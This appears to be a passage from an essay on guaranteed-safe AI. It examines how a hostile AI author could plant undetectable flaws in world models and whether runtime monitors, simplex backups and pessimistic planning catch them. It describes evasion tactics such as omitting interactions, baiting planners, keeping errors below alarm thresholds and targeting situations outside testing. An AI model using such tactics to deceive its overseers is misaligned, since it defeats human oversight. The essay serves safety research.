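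Once developers accept some thresholds, a hostile author can put one in the wrong place, for example by writing that the steel gives way at 60 bar when it gives way at 45. An engineer who reads the model will expect a clause of this kind and may see nothing odd about it, so the error is harder to catch than a claim that the wall stops stretching.

The developers could ask the author to derive the threshold from quantities that testers can measure separately, such as the strength of the steel and the thickness of the wall. To move the threshold, the author would then have to falsify one of those measurements or use a faulty formula, which would also give wrong answers for other tanks. This is probably the best defence that restricting a model's form can offer, but it only works where there is a theory from which to derive the threshold, and no comparable formula gives how many particles of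 a new virus it takes to infect someone.

Interactions between parts cause a similar problem. Hydrogen, for example, can make some steels brittle. Testing the steel in air would not reveal this, and neither would testing the gas in a glass container. Engineers know about this interaction, but there may be others that only a capable AI has worked out. The AI could write an accurate module for each part and leave out the interaction.

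Omitting an interaction in this way gets past most of the restrictions above. The false model contains no strange clause for a critic to notice, each of its modules passes its own tests, and it is shorter than the true model, so a rule that favours simple models would favour it. Nothing in the code points to the missing interaction, so either a critic has to think of it unaided or the developers have to forbid untested combinations altogether.

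### Whether anyone can build such models

Even with an honest author, a readable and cautious model may predict too little to be useful. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that guaranteed-safe AI suits domains that scientists understand well and where chaotic behaviour does not dominate, such as electrical grids and supply chains. She does not think it is a promising way to make chatbots safe. Individual applications might be narrow, but developers could build many of them, and she expects the greatest early benefit from securing critical infrastructure.

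As an example of a simple model that works, Ammann cites a Google DeepMind robot that learned table tennis entirely in simulation. The hardest thing to simulate was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat. The developers represented it with three extra springs, which was good enough for the robot to beat most people. Ammann notes that nobody has certified a limit on this approximation's error, so the robot is evidence that simple models can be useful, but not that they can support a safety proof.

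Engineering in general gives her view some support. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, according to figures cited by Dalrymple and colleagues, and a better theory of structures later helped reduce the rate to below 0.4% per decade. But bridge designers mostly work with materials and loads that others have measured many times, and they are not trying to hide a weak point.

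Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that formal verification can deal with the most serious threats. He gives the example of the Perseverance rover, whose Mars landing software engineers checked with formal methods. The proof covered bugs in the program but did not show that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about 20% of the risk, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of it.

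Dickson's main example is biology. He argues that developers would have to simulate a new virus and the whole human body over several years to predict precisely how the virus would affect someone. One of the most advanced cell simulations in 2022 covered 20 minutes of a single, unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. A specialist in quantum chemistry who commented on *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, an explanation of Dalrymple's wider programme, was similarly pessimistic about smaller scales. Simulating how atomic nuclei move in a cube one nanometre across can take hundreds of processor cores several days.

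Ammann replies that a precise simulation is unnecessary, because her cautious check on viral proteins is enough to rule out infection. This answers Dickson's point about computing power, but a sound overapproximation has to cover every route to harm. Dickson mentions that someone could insert the dangerous DNA directly into a human cell, which the check on viral entry would miss, and biologists may not know all the other routes. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that the function of about 40% of RNA is unknown, and that the proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

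Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the guaranteed-safe framework, has suggested a much narrower task for DNA synthesis machines. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the machine would make only those. No model would have to predict the effects of an unfamiliar sequence, so a hostile author could not fake that prediction. However, an AI could not use the machine to make a new medicine until the board had approved its sequence.

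Greenblatt raises the same difficulty for computer code. In the online discussion of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, he said that building a readable model that predicts the world as well as a powerful AI does was "very likely to be totally unworkable", even with vast amounts of AI labour. He did not think caution would help much. If the model cannot distinguish safe code from code that exploits an unknown security flaw, a cautious verifier has to block both, so no code can be run. Distinguishing them probably requires nearly as much intelligence as the AI has.

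Skalse answered that the model has to predict only the variables that matter for safety. Engineers can prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given size without modelling the Earth's climate. Greenblatt replied that almost anything in the world can influence those variables, so predicting them may be as hard as predicting everything else. He also asked for cases that a world model could check and existing engineering tools could not. Skalse suggested a detailed model of the human body that could show whether a new drug was harmful. That would be valuable, but Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds consider models of this kind far out of reach.

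Dalrymple himself, who writes online as davidad, says in *All of davidad's Comments + Replies* that the approach is most likely to fail through paralysis, in which excessive caution leads the AI to do nothing. He thinks developers could avoid this for some ambitious tasks, such as robots that install solar panels and speak to people only from a fixed script. Such a task limits what the AI can encounter, which makes a small, cautious model more plausible.

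Ammann and Dickson also disagree about how much AI can help. Ammann does not want AI to write world models by itself, because its mistakes or hostile aims could enter the model. She proposes narrow AI systems that suggest edits and look for surprising consequences, while human experts write the model and can still audit all of it. Dickson expects AI to be useful for proofs but thinks modelling is the harder step. He thinks only a superintelligent AI would make a major difference to modelling, and by then it would be too late. Language models have since written accurate models of several board games, but those games had complete written rules.

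Ammann's division of labour gives a hostile author fewer opportunities to hide flaws, at least while the model is small. In a large project, experts might accept thousands of plausible suggestions from the AI without checking the evidence for each one. The finished model could then contain an obfuscated flaw even though humans had approved it. If the experts did check everything, the work would move at human speed, which makes Dickson's doubts about complex domains harder to answer.

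A working example would help settle much of this. One reviewer of *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* reported that the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency had given Dalrymple's programme $74 million over four years, and was concerned that the programme had produced no prototype after two years. A later comment noted that the agency had asked for small, self-contained demonstrations in settings such as Atari games. A success would show that the parts of the system can work together, but it would provide little evidence about whether a readable model can cover an interaction that nobody has discovered, because the rules of an Atari game are available in full.

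## Whether checks during use catch the error in time

Every audit and test can miss an interaction that a model leaves out, but the omission does no harm until the AI acts in a situation where the interaction matters. An observation then differs from the model's prediction, so developers can keep comparing the two while the AI is working and take control away from it when they diverge. This helps only if the takeover takes effect before the damage is done.

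### Monitors, backups and short horizons

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend watching an AI during use for signs that its world model is inaccurate, and disabling the AI if they appear. Because a moving car still needs steering after its main controller stops, they also want a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state. Their proposal combines three devices:

- A *runtime monitor* compares each prediction with what the sensors then report.
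- A *backup controller* does something simpler and more cautious than the AI, such as pulling over to the side of the road.
- A *short verified horizon* means that the verifier approves the AI's plan for only a limited number of steps. If the verifier has not approved a new plan by then, the system shuts down or enters a safe mode.

A short plan is easier to verify, but it leaves less time to verify the next one. If each proof takes five seconds, a plan that lasts two seconds is useless. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* concludes that the right balance depends on the application.

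One critic, commenting on that post, called runtime monitoring an excellent idea but "entirely pointless" for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. This is a fair objection to a promise of unconditional safety, but when the guarantee depends on the world model, a monitor is still necessary to check the model.

### The black-box simplex design

Engineers have long paired an untrusted controller with a trusted backup, in a design called the Simplex architecture. The backup has to be provably safe, which is hard to achieve for complicated machines. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, removed that requirement. ("CPS" stands for cyber-physical systems, which are machines under software control.) At each step, their design works as follows:

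1. The advanced controller, which could be a powerful AI, proposes one command.
2. The backup controller proposes a sequence that starts with this command and then brings the system to safety.
3. A decision module uses a model of the system to check that the whole sequence is safe, and that the system would stay safe if it repeated the last command forever.
4. If the sequence passes, the module stores it and carries out its first command, which is the one the AI wanted.
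5. If the sequence fails, or the check takes too long, the module carries out the next command from the sequence it already has in store.

The AI can therefore act only when the module has confirmed that a safe sequence will be available afterwards. The safety proof is that the system starts with a safe sequence stored, and the module replaces it only with another safe one, so a safe sequence is always available even if both controllers are unreliable.

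Mehmood and colleagues tested the design on simulated F-16 aircraft flying towards each other across a circle. The backup used neural networks designed for encounters between two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them pass within 175 feet of each other. With the decision module, all three stayed at least 1,602 feet apart, above the required 1,500. The module also kept 15 aircraft beyond the required distance, by half a foot. With four aircraft, both versions were safe, but the module interfered less with the planned routes than the networks alone did.

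The results show that a simple checker can make two unreliable controllers safe if the checker's model is right. Mehmood and colleagues say their method assumes an accurate model, which they don't consider overly burdensome because conventional control theory assumes the same. That assumption is reasonable for aircraft, whose equations of motion are in textbooks, but less reasonable for an AI-written model. If a hostile author writes that an irreversible step is reversible, the module will store an escape route that does not exist.

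The module can allow for small errors. In a test with seven simulated robots, it allowed for errors of up to 0.02 in each component of a robot's position and velocity at every step, and it took about two milliseconds to compute all the places the robots could then reach. This allowance covers any error within its limits, whatever the source. A monitor can notice a larger error more easily, but by then the system is in a state the module did not account for, and the stored sequence may no longer be safe.

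A better protection is to give the backup a different model. In an example about self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the backup should use its own world model, with weaker assumptions, and maintain a smaller set of safety rules. The main model might predict what pedestrians will do, while the backup's model needs little more than the car's braking distance. A false claim about pedestrians would then not affect the backup, unless the hostile author wrote both models. Wang and colleagues add that a safeguard can fail along with the planner if both rely on the same corrupted camera or map.

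### The (1 − ε)ⁿ bound and its premise

The bound from Dalrymple and colleagues uses ε, the largest chance that the model is wrong at any one step, and n, the number of steps. If ε is one in a million and n is 1,000, a plan that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least 99.9%, even if the errors come in clusters. Testers could support that value of ε with about three million independent observations that all agree with the model.

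The formula holds only if ε is the probability that the model is wrong at the steps the AI will actually take, but the testers measured how often it was wrong in the situations they observed. A hostile author puts the error outside those situations. All three million observations agree with the model, and then the AI follows a plan that reaches the trigger at step 600, where the model is certain to be wrong. The probability that the model is right throughout this plan is therefore zero, regardless of the measured ε.

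The calculation can fail even if the AI's plans don't lead directly to the trigger. If they make the trigger 1,000 times more common than it was in the test, the true ε is one in 1,000 and the bound falls to 37%.

Splitting a long plan into shorter ones helps only because it allows new observations between plans. If the developers divide the 1,000 steps into 100 plans of ten steps, each plan has a bound of 99.999%, but the bound for all 100 together is still 99.9%. If reality departs from the model gradually, the next plan starts from the latest sensor readings, and the verifier can take the change into account. But the new observations come too late if the disaster happens within a single ten-step plan.

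### Why planners run into the errors

Unlike a passive tester, who takes situations as they come, a planner chooses among them. Suppose an AI compares 10,000 plans, and the model is right about all of them except one, which it wrongly rates as the best. Someone picking at random would choose that plan once in 10,000 times, but the planner chooses it every time, without any bad intent.

Experiments in model-based reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns a model of its environment and plans with it, have shown this effect. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) describes a case from Boney and colleagues in which a planner kept adjusting its plan to do better according to the model, and the predicted result stayed high while the true result got worse. The paper treats such plans as adversarial examples, inputs that exploit a network's mistakes, and measures how often two standard planning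 methods produce them with published world models. The models failed to detect these plans, and limiting the size of the actions removed only some of them.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a more general result. It calls a model exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real environment, and proves that this is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large. The definition also covers harmless reversals between two policies that are almost equally good, so the theorem doesn't show that the mistakes will be dangerous. The paper also derives a safe horizon, a plan length within which a looser form of exploitation can be avoided, which gives some theoretical support for verifying only short plans.

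All this makes things easier for a hostile author, who can add bait to the model instead of waiting for a natural trigger or finding an accomplice. For example, the model could wrongly predict that an unusual combination of valve settings is safe and cuts costs by 5%. The test doesn't catch the error because nobody uses that combination during it, but an honest planner looking for savings finds the combination on the first day of use.

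Two experiments that Wang and colleagues review come close to this. In one, Lambert and colleagues deliberately altered the last layer of a neural network that modelled a cart balancing a pole. A controller using the altered network did much worse, although the network's predictions fitted recorded data as well as before. In the other, TrojanWorld, an attacker supplied a corrupted world model to an otherwise unchanged decision system, and particular scenes in a simulator triggered the bad behaviour. Both experiments used small simulated tasks and neither involved readable code, but they show that someone who controls the model can damage decisions without making its ordinary predictions noticeably worse.

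Bait also has a disadvantage for the author, because testers can run the same planner before anyone relies on the model. If the plans it ranks highest fall into 100 types, the testers need to investigate only 100 things instead of millions. They can try the harmless ones and compare the model's predictions for the rest with those of a rival model. An author who leaves out the bait avoids this search, but the planner will then reach the error only by chance. The search helps testers less if the AI later receives different goals or more computing power, since it may then find plans that did not come up in the test.

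### Pessimistic planning

The usual remedy is to make the planner avoid plans whose results are uncertain. A method called MOPO subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each plan's predicted reward. A plan with a predicted reward of 15 and a penalty of 8 scores 7, so the planner prefers a plan with a predicted reward of 10 and a penalty of 1, which scores 9. MOReL, a related method, builds a version of the model that assumes poor outcomes where its predictions are uncertain.

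Wang and colleagues find that such methods can improve performance on the tasks studied, but that these results alone do not show physical safety. Another method, COMBO, was developed in response to cases where unreliable uncertainty estimates made performance worse. Too much pessimism also stops an AI from collecting the data that would reduce its uncertainty.

An uncertainty estimate doesn't help if the hostile author supplies it, because the author can write that the dangerous plan is certain to succeed. Planning for the worst prediction among several rival models avoids this only if one of them predicts the danger. Developers could instead measure how far a plan departs from their own records. Boney and colleagues did something similar by training a network on recorded sequences of states and actions, then using it to discourage plans unlike those sequences. In the valve example, the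 planner would avoid the unusual settings because nobody had used them, whatever the model predicted.

This method doesn't require anyone to trust the author, but it makes the AI less useful, because a new medicine or a more efficient factory also departs from the record. It can also fail when each step of a plan looks familiar but the combination is new. More recent methods try to preserve more of the AI's usefulness. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* describes ACID, which penalizes plans using a measure of prediction error, with reported gains on four world models. Those gains came from handling accidental errors, and an author who knew the measure could look for errors it misses.

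### Low stakes and high stakes

If some errors will get through, it matters how much damage each one does. In *low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of AI debate, distinguishes high-stakes settings, where a single decision can be catastrophic, from low-stakes ones. In a low-stakes setting, a few decisions can't do much harm, and people can collect new data and retrain the AI before anything irreversible happens, so only its average behaviour over a long period matters.

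Christiano makes this precise. Let ρ be the largest loss any one decision can cause, k the number of decisions the AI makes before the developers can retrain it on new data, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is for the total loss, compared with an AI that shares its developers' aims, to grow no faster than ρk√T. Because √T grows more slowly than T, the average loss per decision would then shrink as T grows.

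As a rough example that ignores the formula's constant factor, if ρ is $100 and k is 10, the loss over 10,000 decisions is about $100,000, or $10 per decision. Over a million decisions, it is about $1 million, or $1 per decision. The formula doesn't help if ρk is as large as everything at stake, because the AI could then do all the damage before anyone retrained it.

Christiano was writing about training an AI, but the distinction applies to world models too. In a low-stakes setting, the loss is at most ρk the first time the AI reaches a confined error. The developers can then correct the model or stop using it in similar situations. A hostile author could plant 100 separate errors and cause that loss 100 times, but the developers would probably replace the author long before the losses reached that number.

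For correction to work, the AI must also be unable to interfere with it, and people must be able to recognise that something has gone wrong. Christiano warns that a situation can deteriorate through many small changes that humans don't understand, even when no single decision is important.

The correction also has to use accurate records. Wang and colleagues point out that if a backup replaces the AI's command but the record still lists the original one, a new model will learn the wrong consequence for that command. In the worst case, a dangerous command would look harmless because the backup had prevented the accident.

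### A power-grid controller with slow drift

Suppose an AI runs an electrical grid, one of the applications Ammann favours, and decides how much power each transformer carries. Temperatures above 120 degrees damage the transformers. The world model predicts that one transformer will settle at 90 degrees under an unusual pattern of demand, but its temperature keeps rising by half a degree a minute.

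The monitor raises an alarm after six minutes, when the temperature is three degrees above the prediction. A backup controller then moves the load to other transformers, which stops the rise within ten minutes. By then the transformer has reached 98 degrees, which is too low to damage it. This works even though nobody has found the false rule, because the backup responds the same way whether the model, the weather or a faulty sensor caused the alarm.

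The result depends on the speed of the drift. The takeover works if the alarm threshold plus the rise during the delay is smaller than the safety margin:

| Rise per minute | Time until the alarm | Temperature when the rise stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 degrees | 6 minutes | 98 degrees | No damage |
| 2 degrees | 1.5 minutes | 113 degrees | No damage |
| 5 degrees | 36 seconds | 143 degrees without a cut-off | Damage before the backup takes effect |

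A lower threshold would give earlier warning but more false alarms. If the monitor takes a reading every minute and gives a false alarm once in 100,000 readings, a grid with 1,000 transformers will have about 14 false alarms a day. Operators might start to ignore them.

A hostile author could respond, for example, by keeping the error below three degrees, so that the transformers age faster but the alarm never goes off. A monitor that adds up evidence over time can catch this. If individual readings vary randomly by about one degree, the average of 100 independent readings varies by only a tenth of a degree, so a constant error of half a degree is easy to detect.

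The author could also choose a trigger that affects every transformer at once, such as a heatwave, so that none has spare capacity and moving the load fails. The operators would then need a cruder backup, such as a switch that cuts the power at 110 degrees whatever the model predicts. Some customers would lose power, which is expensive and can endanger people who depend on it, but the equipment would be undamaged and engineers could restore the supply. The switch would also protect against the fastest drift in the table, if it worked within two minutes.

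Monitoring therefore works well here because the harm shows up in a quantity that sensors already measure, there is time to act, and the final safeguard does not use the AI-written model.

### A released organism

Suppose an AI proposes releasing a modified bacterium to clean up an oil spill. The world model predicts that once the oil is gone, the population will halve every day until it dies out. But the bacterium can also feed on something in the soil, so its numbers double every day instead.

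The monitor easily detects this error. If there are a million bacteria when the oil runs out, the model predicts about 8,000 a week later, but the surveyors find about 128 million. This gap is much stronger evidence against the model than a transformer that is three degrees too warm. But the AI's controller cannot take the bacteria back, and the backup has nothing to switch to.

The black-box simplex design would not have prevented the release. Its decision module has to find a safe sequence of commands that begins with the release, and the only candidate for an escape route is to do nothing and wait for the bacteria to die. The false claim in the model that makes the release look harmless also makes this escape route look safe. The developers could make the module refuse the release by requiring every escape route to work even if the disputed claim is false.

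They could also try to limit the possible harm by making the bacterium depend on a nutrient that does not occur in nature. This would help, but even a very rare failure matters at a large enough scale. If one cell in a billion can live without the nutrient, a sealed trial with a million cells has about a one in 1,000 chance of including such a cell. A release of a trillion cells would include about 1,000 of them. A hostile author who knew the size of the trial could rely on that difference.

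Staged trials are still worth doing because they turn one irreversible decision into several smaller ones, most of which the developers can reverse. They catch errors that appear in a laboratory or a fenced field. The release itself remains a high-stakes step, and monitoring cannot catch an error in time if it appears only after release.

### Where monitoring is enough

Other applications fall between these two cases, depending on what people can observe and undo:

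| Application | First sign of the error | Fallback | Does monitoring protect against it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow warehouse robot | An obstacle is closer than predicted | Stop | Usually |
| Self-driving car | A gap in traffic closes faster than predicted | Brake or pull over | Sometimes, because there may be only seconds to act |
| Software update | Crashes or strange activity | Restore the old version | Against crashes, but not against the theft of data |
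| DNA order | Possibly none until someone is ill | None once someone has used the DNA to cause harm | No |

Even in favourable cases, there is little evidence that monitors work in time. Wang and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Domberg and Schildbach that used a world model's prediction errors to detect changed dynamics in simulation and unexpected forces on a real quadcopter. The study did not show that a backup could then have prevented an accident. Wang and colleagues also warn that a correct alarm can still come too late for the backup to recover.

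Developers can sometimes move an application into the safer group. A DNA company could hold unfamiliar orders for a month while a laboratory tested harmless fragments, and a grid operator could install spare transformers. But someone has to judge which actions are reversible, and that judgement is a prediction about the world. If the prediction comes from the hostile author's model, the AI may treat a high-stakes decision as a low-stakes one, and the developers will learn of the mistake only when they try to undo the decision.
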